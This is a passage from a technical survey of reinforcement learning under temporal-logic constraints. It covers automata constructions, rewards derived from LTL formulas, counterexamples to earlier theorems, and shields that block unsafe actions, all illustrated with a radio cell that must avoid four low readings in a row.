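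No deterministic Büchi automaton of any size can express F G ¬low. Vardi's proof supposes that one exists and feeds it good readings until it reaches an accepting state, which it must do because any trace with only good readings from some point on satisfies the formula. The proof then feeds it one low, followed by good readings until it reaches an accepting state again, and repeats this step. Because the automaton has finitely many states, it eventually reaches the same accepting state twice. Repeating the readings between these two visits forever gives a trace that the automaton accepts, although it contains infinitely many lows.

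A nondeterministic Büchi automaton can express the formula with two states. It can stay in a waiting state for any number of steps and then jump to an accepting state in which any low reading ends the run. However, nondeterministic choices like this can give wrong probabilities when the environment is random. For example, the formula X low ∨ X ¬low is always true, but a nondeterministic automaton could choose at step 0 which half to check at step 1. If the agent shares at step 0, the next reading is low with probability 1/2, so a choice made before that reading is right half the time. A calculation based on this automaton would give the formula a probability of 1/2 instead of 1.

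Limit-deterministic Büchi automata, as defined by Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues (2017) in *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata*, allow choices only before a run enters the part that contains all the accepting transitions. Inside this part, every next state is fixed, and the run never leaves. The two-state automaton for F G ¬low has this form once a dead state is added for the runs that fail. For F G a ∨ F G b, the jump into this part settles both when the stable period starts and whether a or b will hold in it.

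Courcoubetis and Yannakakis introduced these automata, building on earlier work by Vardi, to decide whether an MDP satisfies a formula with probability 1. Researchers then largely neglected them in favour of deterministic Rabin automata, which also give the exact probability when it is below 1. *Lazy Probabilistic Model Checking without Determinisation* (2013) quotes a description of the standard construction of Rabin automata as "notoriously resistant to efficient implementations". Esparza and colleagues partly credit the renewed interest in the earlier automata to a 2016 translation by Sickert and others, which also handles exact probabilities and performs better in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) states that the automaton is exponential rather than doubly exponential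 in size if no "until" occurs inside an "always". For other formulas it is about as large as a Rabin automaton.

### The product of the cell and the automaton

The product MDP combines the MDP of the cell, which describes what the agent can do, with the dip automaton, which encodes the requirement. Each of its states pairs an environment state with an automaton state. An action changes the environment state with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton then moves according to whether the new reading is low.

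The cell has two states and the automaton has five, which makes ten pairs. Only six of them can occur, since a good reading always goes with a count of 0 and a low one with a count of 1, 2 or 3, until a violation makes the reading irrelevant. Merging the two violated pairs leaves five states:

| Count | Next count after "share" | Next count after "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
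| 1 | 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or violated, each with probability 1/2 | 0 |
| violated | violated | violated |

"Never four lows in a row" is now "never enter the violated state", a condition on the current state. The policy that holds only after three straight lows now depends only on that state. It shares at 0, 1 and 2 and holds at 3.

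*Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) states that the probability that a policy meets the acceptance condition in the product of an MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton equals the probability that the corresponding policy satisfies the formula in the original MDP. This holds because each trace has exactly one run in a deterministic automaton, so the automaton adds no randomness.

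With the table, repeated halving is enough to compute how quickly an agent that always shares breaks the dip requirement. All the probability starts at count 0. At each step, half of the probability at every count moves up by one and the other half returns to 0. Any probability that moves up from count 3 represents a violation and stays there.

| Steps | 4 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
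| Probability of four lows in a row so far | 6.3% | 24.5% | 63.9% | 88.1% | 97.3% |

The agent has about a 97% chance of breaking the rule within 100 steps. After the first few steps, the chance that it hasn't broken the rule shrinks by 3.6% every second. A quick estimate that splits the 100 readings into 25 separate blocks of four gives only 80%, because it misses every run of lows that straddles two blocks.

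### Planning when the model is known

If the designer knows all the transition probabilities, a computer can find the best policy without any learning. For a safety formula, the highest satisfaction probability is 1 minus the lowest probability of ever reaching a violated state. Let v(q) be that lowest probability when starting from count q. Then v(violated) = 1, and at count 3

v(3) = min(½ · 1 + ½ · v(0), v(0)),

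where the first term is for sharing and the second for holding. The other counts have similar equations. The smallest solution is 0 at every count from 0 to 3, so the agent can satisfy the dip requirement with certainty.

This answer depends on "hold" never being followed by a low reading. If a reading after "hold" were still low one time in ten, every policy would eventually produce four lows in a row, so the probability of satisfying the rule over an unending run would be 0. The planner would then have to set a time limit. Over 100 steps, an agent that always holds would break the rule with a probability of about 0.9%, and no policy could do better.

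In the original cell, many policies satisfy the requirement with certainty, including one that never shares, so the planner must choose among them by reward. It can remove "share" at count 3 from the table, which is close to what the shields of 2015 do, and maximise the discounted reward over what remains. The best remaining policy shares at counts 0, 1 and 2 and has a discounted return of 9.48 at γ = 0.9, compared with 10 for always sharing, so the dip requirement lowers the return by about 5%. Over a long run, the agent spends 8/15 of its time at count 0, 4/15 at 1, 2/15 at 2 and 1/15 at 3, the only count at which it holds.

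Robotics researchers worked on the same combination around 2011, with tasks such as "visit regions A, B and C infinitely often, and never enter B except directly from D". In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) note that earlier methods only maximised the probability of satisfying the formula and ignored the robot's long-run performance. Among policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1, they looked for the one with the lowest average cost between visits to a chosen place, such as a data upload point. Minimising the cost per step would not work, because a robot can save energy by never uploading anything. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy only under restrictions that they call heavy, and otherwise returns one that may not be optimal.

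When the task is to reach a goal, the calculation mirrors the one for safety. *Incremental Temporal Logic Synthesis of Control Policies for Robots* (2012) covers tasks that a robot can complete in finite time, and maximises the probability of reaching a product state in which the automaton accepts. For tasks that never end, the planner first finds groups of product states in which the agent can stay forever and meet the acceptance condition with probability 1. For F G ¬low in the cell, count 0 alone forms such a group, because the agent can hold there forever. The satisfaction probability is then the probability of reaching one of these groups. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) uses this reduction for formulas in full LTL.

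Standard software can solve the resulting problem. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) gives a reward only for entering one of the groups. Without discounting, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching a group, and a linear programme maximises it. The size of the product limits this method. A network model with 1,000 states has at most 5,000 product states with the dip automaton and at most 287,000 with "at most three lows in any thirteen". With "at most 15 in any 60", there are too many product states for the planner to list.

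These methods all need the transition probabilities in advance. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (2014) keeps the Rabin automaton and the aim of maximising the satisfaction probability, but its planner has to learn the transition probabilities from experience. The automaton doesn't have to be learned, because it depends only on the formula. In the cell, the only unknowns would be the chances of a low reading after "share" and after "hold".

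## Rewards derived from formulas, from 2014

A planner that first learns the transition probabilities must store them, which becomes impractical as the environment grows. The alternative is to turn the automaton's acceptance condition into a reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) were the first to try this, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. In some environments their reward favours the wrong policy, and so does the reward in the first method that followed theirs.

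### One reward for each Rabin pair

A deterministic Rabin automaton has one or more pairs of state sets, G and B, and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues give each pair its own reward on the product MDP, which is positive for every step in G, negative for every step in B, and zero elsewhere. The dip automaton needs one pair, with counts 0 to 3 in G and the violated state in B. The agent learns one policy per pair, and the designer then checks which policies satisfy the formula with probability 1.

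Their theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Then, for at least one pair, every optimal policy also does so if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The theorem doesn't specify either threshold. On a 5 × 5 grid, they used rewards of 500 and −500 with γ = 0.98. They left open whether the method finds the best policy when no policy satisfies the formula with probability 1.

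Their larger example is a road network with two traffic signals and a time step of 15 seconds. One clause of the formula gives pedestrians 45 seconds to cross, by requiring a signal that has just turned red to stay red for three steps:

**G(green ∧ X ¬green → XX ¬green ∧ XXX ¬green)**

This has the same form as the cell's recovery clause. The whole specification needs a 37-state automaton, which combined with 320 road states gives 11,840 product states. The controller was first computed from an inaccurate traffic model and then improved by learning on the simulated roads, after which it often satisfied the formula.

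Two of their practical techniques apply directly to the cell. The chance of a low reading after "share" is the same at every count, so one observation can update the estimates for all four counts. The automaton never leaves the violated state, and an agent that stays there learns nothing more about satisfying the formula, so they reset the automaton after each violation and let the agent continue.

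### Rewards without penalties

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) switched to limit-deterministic Büchi automata in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. These have no set of states that a run must eventually avoid, so the reward needs no penalty and the agent learns a single policy. The agent jumps into the accepting part of the automaton by taking an extra action.

Some of these automata have several accepting sets, and a run must visit every one of them infinitely often. The automaton for "visit A and B infinitely often", for example, has one set for A and one for B. If every accepting step earned a reward, the agent could stay at A and never visit B. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore keep a list of the sets still to visit. The agent earns a reward only when it reaches a set on the list, and that set is then removed. When the last set is removed, the list is refilled with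 all the others.

They train with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the expected return for each state and action and corrects it after every step, without estimating transition probabilities. On Sadigh and colleagues' 5 × 5 grid, training took 50 iterations instead of 600. In a small Pac-Man level, within about 20,000 episodes, the agent learned to win reliably in around 25 steps. Q-learning with a plain reward for winning won only occasionally and slowly.

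Their first theorem states that the optimal policy satisfies the formula if any policy does, where "satisfies" means with probability above zero. Their second theorem states that the optimal policy maximises the satisfaction probability, but the argument relies on satisfying the formula being the only source of reward, which isn't quite true. A trace that visits accepting states for a while and then fails also collects reward, and a trace that satisfies the formula slowly collects less than one that does so quickly. The later version, *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019), adds neural networks for continuous states but restricts its guarantees to finite MDPs.

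### The counterexample

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that Sadigh and colleagues' theorem is false. Their environment is a 2 × 2 grid with two actions. "Rest" keeps the agent where it is. "Go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The agent starts in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The formula is

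**(F G g₀ ∨ F G g₁) ∧ G ¬b**

so the agent must settle in one of the two good cells and never enter the bad one. This is easy. It goes once, reaches g₀ or g₁, and rests there forever, which satisfies the formula with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. Under the reward for g₀, staying in g₁ earns no positive reward, so the agent leaves. On leaving, it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the bad cell with probability p. If x is its best chance of reaching g₀ safely from the start, then x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the g₁ reward gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 1/2, both are 2/3. Each learned policy therefore enters the bad cell in one run out of three, although a policy exists that never enters it. A higher discount factor or a larger penalty doesn't help, because under either reward only one of the two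 good cells is acceptable.

The mistake is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues state without proof. They claim that if a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, a single pair accounts for every group of states in which the policy can end up. In the grid, the successful policy ends up in g₀ on some runs and in g₁ on others, and each needs a different pair.

Hahn and colleagues also found a problem that occurs with a single pair and no penalties. Suppose a steady policy makes an accepting step every ten steps, while a risky policy has a 1/2 chance of making only accepting steps and a 1/2 chance of making none. The steady policy satisfies the formula with certainty, and the risky one with probability 1/2. If every accepting step gives a reward of 1, the risky policy averages 0.5 per step and the steady policy 0.1, so the agent chooses the risky one. The reward depends on how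 often accepting steps occur, but the formula only requires that they occur infinitely many times.

### Making the return equal the probability

Hahn and colleagues add a new final state to the product. Each accepting step leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent earns a reward only there. A run with infinitely many accepting steps reaches the final state with probability 1, however far apart those steps are. A run with only k accepting steps reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is about 3% for k = 3 and ζ = 0.99. They proved that when ζ is above some threshold less than 1, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching the final state also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

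The threshold depends on two quantities that the designer doesn't know in advance: the number of accepting steps that a failing run can make before it settles, and the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. In a test with 41 states, one action led to a dead end through a chain of accepting steps, and the other led to success through a chain with no accepting steps. The second action is better for every ζ, but if ζ is 1/2, the 20 accepting steps before the dead end already give a 0.999999 chance of reaching the final state. Q-learning couldn't distinguish this from 1, so it learned a mix of the two actions that succeeded half the time. Its estimate for the bad action fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999, where an agent makes 10,000 accepting steps on average before it receives a reward. On 21 small models, including the counterexample grid, the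 learned probabilities agreed with those from a model checker.

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues pointed out that Q-learning can fail on this construction. Without discounting, a value of 1 in every state is a consistent solution, even for states from which success is impossible. If all the estimates start at 1, Q-learning never lowers them. The planning equations for the cell have the same ambiguity, but a planner can pick the smallest solution.

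They therefore use two discount factors. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts what follows by γ_B. Any other state pays nothing and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. As both factors approach 1, with 1 − γ shrinking faster than 1 − γ_B, the expected return of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability. Beyond some threshold below 1, the optimal policy therefore also maximises that probability. The three rules value the steady policy and the gamble as follows, with the discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues used in their experiments:

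| Rule | Steady policy | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each accepting step, averaged over time | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Chance of reaching the final state | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Here too, the threshold depends on the environment. If the steady policy made an accepting step only every 2,000 steps, its value under the third rule would be 0.34, and the agent would gamble again.

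One of their experiments used a formula of the same form as the counterexample, on a grid where the robot slips sideways a fifth of the time. The shortest route to a safe cell carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, the agent had learned a longer route that almost surely avoids unsafe cells.

Two later variations change the discounting. Eventual discounting, from 2023, discounts only at accepting steps, which amounts to setting γ to 1. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) extends its guarantee to agents that must handle many formulas. The policy with the highest return falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting steps on failing runs, where γ is now the factor at accepting steps. With γ = 0.99 and three such steps, the gap is at most about 6 percentage points. The drawback is that the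 agent gains nothing by being quick. For F a, reaching a after a million steps gives the same return as reaching it at once. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) pursues the other variation, which replaces discounting with the average reward per step. A fixed reward for each accepting step isn't enough for this, as the table shows.

### Many policies with the same return

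For the dip formula, the states for counts 0 to 3 are accepting and the violated state is not, so under the rule with two discount factors, every policy that never violates the formula earns exactly 1. These include the policies that hold only after three straight lows, never share, or share once and then hold forever. The policy that always shares earns 0.24 with γ_B = 0.99 and 0.03 with γ_B = 0.999, approaching its true satisfaction probability of 0.

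The satisfying policy the agent learns then depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Hahn and colleagues' software, Mungojerrie, picks at random among the actions with the highest estimated probability. In the cell, the resulting policy would share half the time at counts 0, 1 and 2 and hold at 3. It would share in 42 seconds out of 85, while the dip requirement allows sharing in 14 out of 15.

### Reward machines and the break-even fine

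The operators also want the reward to include sharing. One way to do this is with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that reads the propositions at each step, changes state and outputs a reward. For the cell, its states are the counts 0 to 3. It outputs 1 whenever the agent shares. If a low reading arrives at count 3, it subtracts a penalty c and returns to count 0, much like Sadigh and colleagues' reset. Ordinary Q-learning works on this reward as long as the agent can see both the count and the reading. A reward machine can output any amounts the designer chooses, so maximising its output doesn't necessarily maximise the probability of satisfying a formula. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines such machines with the acceptance conditions of automata on infinite traces. The reward machines that Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai built for STL in 2026 are designed to maximise the satisfaction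 probability.

In the cell, at count 3, holding earns 0 and leads to count 0. Sharing earns 1 and incurs the fine c half the time, and it also leads to count 0, either through a good reading or through the reset. Since both actions lead to the same count, only the immediate rewards matter, which are 1 − c/2 on average for sharing and 0 for holding. Any fine above 2 therefore produces the policy that the operators want, while with a fine below 2 the agent always shares.

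The penalty for each low reading also had a break-even value of 2, but the fine applied only to the fourth low reading in a row.

The value of 2 depends on several details of the cell:

| Change to the cell, at γ = 0.9 | Break-even fine |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The fine falls due one second later | 2.22 |
| After a violation the count stays at 3, so a fifth low costs another fine | 1.15 |
| A violation ends the episode | none needed |
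| A low reading follows "share" one time in ten instead of one in two | 10 |
| A low reading follows "hold" one time in ten instead of never | 2.5 |

In the fourth row, sharing at count 3 gains 1 but risks the entire future return, an expected loss of 4.26. In the last row, which matters most in practice, holding also carries a risk, so the agent can no longer escape the fine completely, and a very large fine also discourages it from sharing at lower counts. The designer must therefore avoid setting the fine too high as well as too low.

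In the cell, a few lines of arithmetic give the break-even fine because both actions at count 3 lead to the same future and the probabilities are known. In a real network, the fine depends on each action's chance of leading to a violation and on how much future reward each action puts at risk, both of which the agent is supposed to learn. Several rules with separate fines would also interact.

In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) derived a general value for the weight in a related problem. They multiply the reward for satisfying the formula by this weight and add it to the ordinary reward. The formula takes priority if the weight exceeds the range of the ordinary reward divided by ε(1 − γ), where ε is the gap between the best policies for the formula and all the others. The only deterministic policy in the cell that violates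 the dip formula is the one that always shares, and with eventual discounting at 0.99 the gap is about 75. The bound gives a weight of 0.13, roughly 19 times the smallest weight that works. If the agent may randomise, there is no gap, because a policy that shares at count 3 once in a million times is almost as good for the formula as one that never does. Shah and colleagues note that the gap is usually unknown and tune the weight by trial.

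### When rewards come too rarely

The dip formula gives a reward at every step until a violation, so the agent gets frequent feedback. Formulas that require reaching goals often give no reward for a long time. In FlatWorld, one of Shah and colleagues' test environments, an agent moves around a plane and must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region without ever entering a blue one. It reaches an accepting state only after it has visited all three, which random movement rarely achieves. Small purple regions give a separate, ordinary bonus. An agent trained on the sum of both rewards collected 103 in bonuses and never reached an accepting state.

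Hasanbeig and colleagues' list makes feedback more frequent by giving separate accepting sets separate rewards. However, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that the agent can't see the list. The same visit to A may earn a reward one time and nothing the next, and the agent's state doesn't include the reason. The dip requirement raised the same difficulty. Oura and colleagues put the record of visited sets into the automaton, which grows from two states to four for "visit a and b infinitely often and never c". They proved that the agent learns an optimal policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

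Cycle experience replay, Shah and colleagues' own remedy, also rewards partial progress. Before training, a program lists the paths through the automaton that lead from the start to an accepting state or from one accepting state to the next. After each episode, it checks how far the agent got along each path. A path with n transitions gives a reward of 1/n for each new transition the agent completed, and the agent receives the rewards from the path with the highest total.

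For example, suppose that an agent in FlatWorld visits red and then green before the episode ends. The automaton offers three paths:

| Path to the accepting state | Transitions completed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| All three regions at once | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow together | 1 of 2 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 2 of 3 | 2/3 |

The reward is based on the third path. Because the path is chosen afterwards, the designer doesn't need to know which paths are physically possible. The second path is impossible because the green and yellow regions don't overlap. Each transition is rewarded only once until the next accepting state, so the agent can't keep earning the same reward by moving back and forth. In environments with measurable distances, a variant also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next region. Under the paper's assumptions, the policy with the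 highest return still has close to the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

They compared the method with eventual discounting alone in three continuous environments, two of them with simulated robots. The table shows the average number of visits to an accepting state over 50 runs:

| Training reward | Coloured regions in a plane | Robot visiting zones | Robot pressing buttons |
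|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle experience replay plus ordinary reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Eventual discounting plus ordinary reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Eventual discounting only | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The last row shows that rare rewards are a problem even when no ordinary reward competes with them. The weight still mattered for the new method. In FlatWorld, a weight of 100 gave no accepting visits and a bonus of 63, while a weight of 300 gave 2.0 visits and a bonus of 37. Raising the weight to 400 changed little.

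### Formulas not seen in training

The agents so far learn one formula at a time and must be retrained for each new one, even if the operators only change their limit from three lows to two. Jackermeier and Abate train a single policy that can follow formulas absent from its training.

During training, their agent sees random sequences of short instructions, each listing some propositions to make true and some to avoid on the way. The reward is 1 for completing a sequence, −1 for making a forbidden proposition true, which also ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The sequences become longer and harder as the agent improves. For a new formula, a program builds the limit-deterministic automaton, lists the ways to reach and repeat an accepting state, much as in cycle experience replay, and turns each into a sequence of instructions. The agent estimates its chance of completing each sequence, follows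 the most promising one, and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. For example, an agent that may reach either a green or a yellow region can pick yellow because the way to green passes close to a forbidden area.

The DeepLTL paper compares its method with two earlier ones, GCRL-LTL and LTL2Action, on 16 complex formulas that a run can complete in finite time. The formulas are spread over a grid of letters, a simulated robot among coloured zones, and FlatWorld. Each method trained for 15 million steps, and the test covered five training runs with 500 episodes each. DeepLTL succeeded in 96% of episodes on average and 86% on its worst formula, while GCRL-LTL averaged 80% and LTL2Action 61%. On the first formula, DeepLTL needed 10 steps, GCRL-LTL 15 and LTL2Action 29. Of the two earlier methods, only GCRL-LTL could also handle formulas that require visiting regions forever. On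 six of these, DeepLTL completed between 1.3 and 2.6 times as many rounds per episode as GCRL-LTL.

The theorems about optimal policies don't cover these success rates. Jackermeier and Abate also discount every step, which favours quick solutions but loses the guarantee that eventual discounting provides.

This method would handle the dip formula awkwardly. From count 0, the simplest way to keep visiting accepting states is to stay at count 0, so the method would instruct the agent to avoid every low reading, and the agent would never share. Jackermeier and Abate found that, in general, avoiding every departure from the chosen path is too restrictive, so their agent avoids only departures that lower its estimated chances of success by more than a set threshold. With a suitable threshold, it would accept a low reading at count 0 and avoid one at count 3. It would still have no reason to share,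 because its training reward depends only on following the instructions.

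## Shields that block actions, from 2015

An agent that is penalized for a fourth low reading has to cause such readings before it can learn to avoid them. While it explores by choosing "share" or "hold" at random, it breaks the dip requirement once every 340 seconds on average. If the penalty is too small and the agent settles on always sharing, it breaks the requirement about 2,880 times a day. A shield prevents violations from the first step of training. It is a separate component that tracks the state of the formula's automaton and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation.

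Shields come from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of designs too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. The real controller may also coordinate with other crossings and react to sensors, which can make it too complex for a model checker. The shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and enforces only the three rules. Older enforcement methods halted the program at a violation or held back its outputs until they were known to be safe, which is not possible for a traffic light.

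Bloem and colleagues require a shield to be correct, meaning that the rules always hold, and to interfere minimally, meaning that it changes an output only when necessary and as little as possible. Keeping every light red would be correct but would interfere constantly. Minimising interference is hard when a rule has a temporal part. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can correct this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both, but it cannot tell which output the controller should have produced. A wrong guess could cause needless corrections later, so the shield keeps track of both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. After a violation, it may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. If a second violation occurs during that time, it enforces the rules without trying to minimise its corrections.

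### The safety game

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shielding to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A traffic light controller sets the lights directly, but the agent in the radio cell affects throughput only through the environment, so its shield needs a model of what can follow each action. This model, which they call an abstraction, is an automaton that reads actions and observations and rejects sequences that cannot occur. It contains no probabilities. For the cell, it records that the reading after "hold" is always good and that the reading after "share" may be good or low.

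The construction combines the abstraction with the safety automaton of the formula and treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment. In each round, the environment chooses any observation that the abstraction permits, and the agent then picks an action. The agent wins if the game never reaches a violated state. To find the states from which the agent can always win, an algorithm starts with the set of violated states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can move the game into the set, whatever the agent does. When there are no more states to add, the remaining states form the winning region. This takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, according to the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The shield then allows an action only if every possible next state lies in the winning region.

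In the cell, the search stops at once. Count 3 is not lost, because "hold" leads back to count 0, so the winning region contains counts 0 to 3. The only action that can leave this region is "share" at count 3, and that is the only one the shield blocks. An agent that learns under this shield converges on sharing everywhere else:

| Rule that the shield enforces | Average reward per second | Fourth low in a row |
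|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | every 30 seconds on average |
| Dip formula | 14/15 | never |
| G ¬low | 0 | never |

The rule in the last row forces the agent to hold forever, since any sharing could produce a low reading.

The game matters more when actions have delayed effects. Suppose lent capacity takes an extra second to come back, so a reading is certain to be good only after the second "hold". At count 3, directly after sharing, the agent can no longer prevent a violation. The search adds that state to the losing set, so the shield must also block "share" at count 2. Sharing falls from 14 seconds out of 15 to 12.

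Alshiekh and colleagues' own example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. In LTL, the rule for closing the valve is

**G(open ∧ X close → XX close ∧ XXX close)**

which has the same form as the cell's recovery clause. The combined game has 602 states. The resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3. The designer wrote neither threshold. Both follow from the formula and the abstraction.

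### Before or after the agent

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. At count 3 in the cell, the list contains only "hold". A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It also works with an agent that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. Koenighofer and colleagues say some common algorithms can.

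When a shield replaces an action, the designer must choose which reward to assign to the action the agent proposed. If the agent proposes "share" at count 3 and the shield holds instead, the learning algorithm can assign "share" the reward that followed, which is 0. "Share" and "hold" then look equally good at count 3, so the agent may go on proposing "share" forever, which does no harm while the shield is in place. The algorithm can instead punish the proposal, and the agent then usually learns to avoid it. Nothing guarantees this, so the shield has to stay in place after training in both cases.

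Punishment can also distort what the agent learns if it can't see the shield's state. Suppose the agent in the cell sees only whether the last reading was low. It can propose "share" every time and let the shield correct it at count 3, for an average reward of 14/15 a second without punishment. With a punishment above 4, holding after every low reading gives a higher reward in the long run, although the agent then shares only two seconds out of three. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent sees both the environment's state and the shield's. Under that assumption, the shield and environment together form an ordinary MDP, and any algorithm that converges on MDPs converges here too, provided that the shield's corrections don't change over time.

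The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield carries out the first safe action on the list, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions at once.

### Grids, a car and a water tank

In the first experiment, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The bomb rule is the dip requirement with a limit of two. Computing the shield took two seconds. Only the unshielded agents had negative rewards, and the shielded agent learned faster. An unshielded agent given a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best score. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the optimal path.

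In another experiment, a simulated car that learned to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of training without one. In the water tank, all agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced rules about when a submarine must surface for oxygen and left the score unchanged. Alshiekh and colleagues replaced this game with a small Pac-Man maze in the version they published in 2018. Computing the shield for the maze took less than seven seconds, and the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

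These are small simulations, and the abstraction was exact in the grids, so the results don't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong. Later researchers have applied shields to robots, driving, and antenna tilt in mobile networks.

### What the model has to get right

The guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the environment can do. If an observation contradicts the abstraction, the game counts as won for the agent, and the shield enforces nothing from then on. Suppose the abstraction rules out a low reading after "hold", but one in a hundred of those readings is low. The shielded agent then breaks the dip requirement every 25 minutes on average, even though the shield works as designed.

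Correcting the abstraction doesn't solve this. If a low reading can follow either action, the environment can produce four low readings in a row whatever the agent does. Every state is then in the losing set, so no shield can be built. Koenighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. They add that a shield can't correct faulty perception. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state labelled "collision" can't ensure that the vision system recognises a building.

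Requirements without bad prefixes, such as "every dip ends", cause a different problem, because no single low reading forces the shield to act. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the shield blocks only actions that would make the requirement impossible to meet, as when a drone would drain its battery before reaching its destination. This works if the agent keeps exploring, because it then eventually tries every remaining action.

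### When every action carries some risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) adds probabilities to the model. For each action, a model checker computes the risk, which is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks an action if δ times its risk exceeds the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has at least one action available.

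To apply this to the cell, suppose that a reading after "hold" is low one time in ten. The risk of four lows in a row within the next ten readings is then:

| Count | Risk after "hold" | Risk after "share" | Shield blocks "share" if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.55% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.05% | 5.05% | 0.209 |
| 3 | 10.05% | 50.03% | 0.201 |

The operators want the shield to block "share" only at count 3, which requires a δ between 0.201 and 0.209. At 0.25 the shield also blocks sharing at count 2, and at 0.2 it blocks nothing, even though sharing at count 3 leads to a violation half the time. The rule compares ratios, and the ratio at count 3 is almost the same as at count 2, although the risk is ten times as high.

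Koenighofer and colleagues use an absolute limit instead, with a predefined action or the safest one as the fallback if no action passes. With a limit of 20% in the cell, the shield allows sharing at counts 0 to 2 and blocks it at count 3, but the limit covers only the next ten readings. Under this shield, an agent that shares whenever it can breaks the rule every 150 seconds on average, while one that always holds breaks it about every three hours.

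Even within the horizon, the limit doesn't bound the total risk. In the review's example, the probability of reaching a bad state must stay below 10% over four steps, and any policy that takes a risky action at most once meets this limit. The shield checks each step on the assumption that the agent will be careful from then on, so it allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it every time exceeds the limit.

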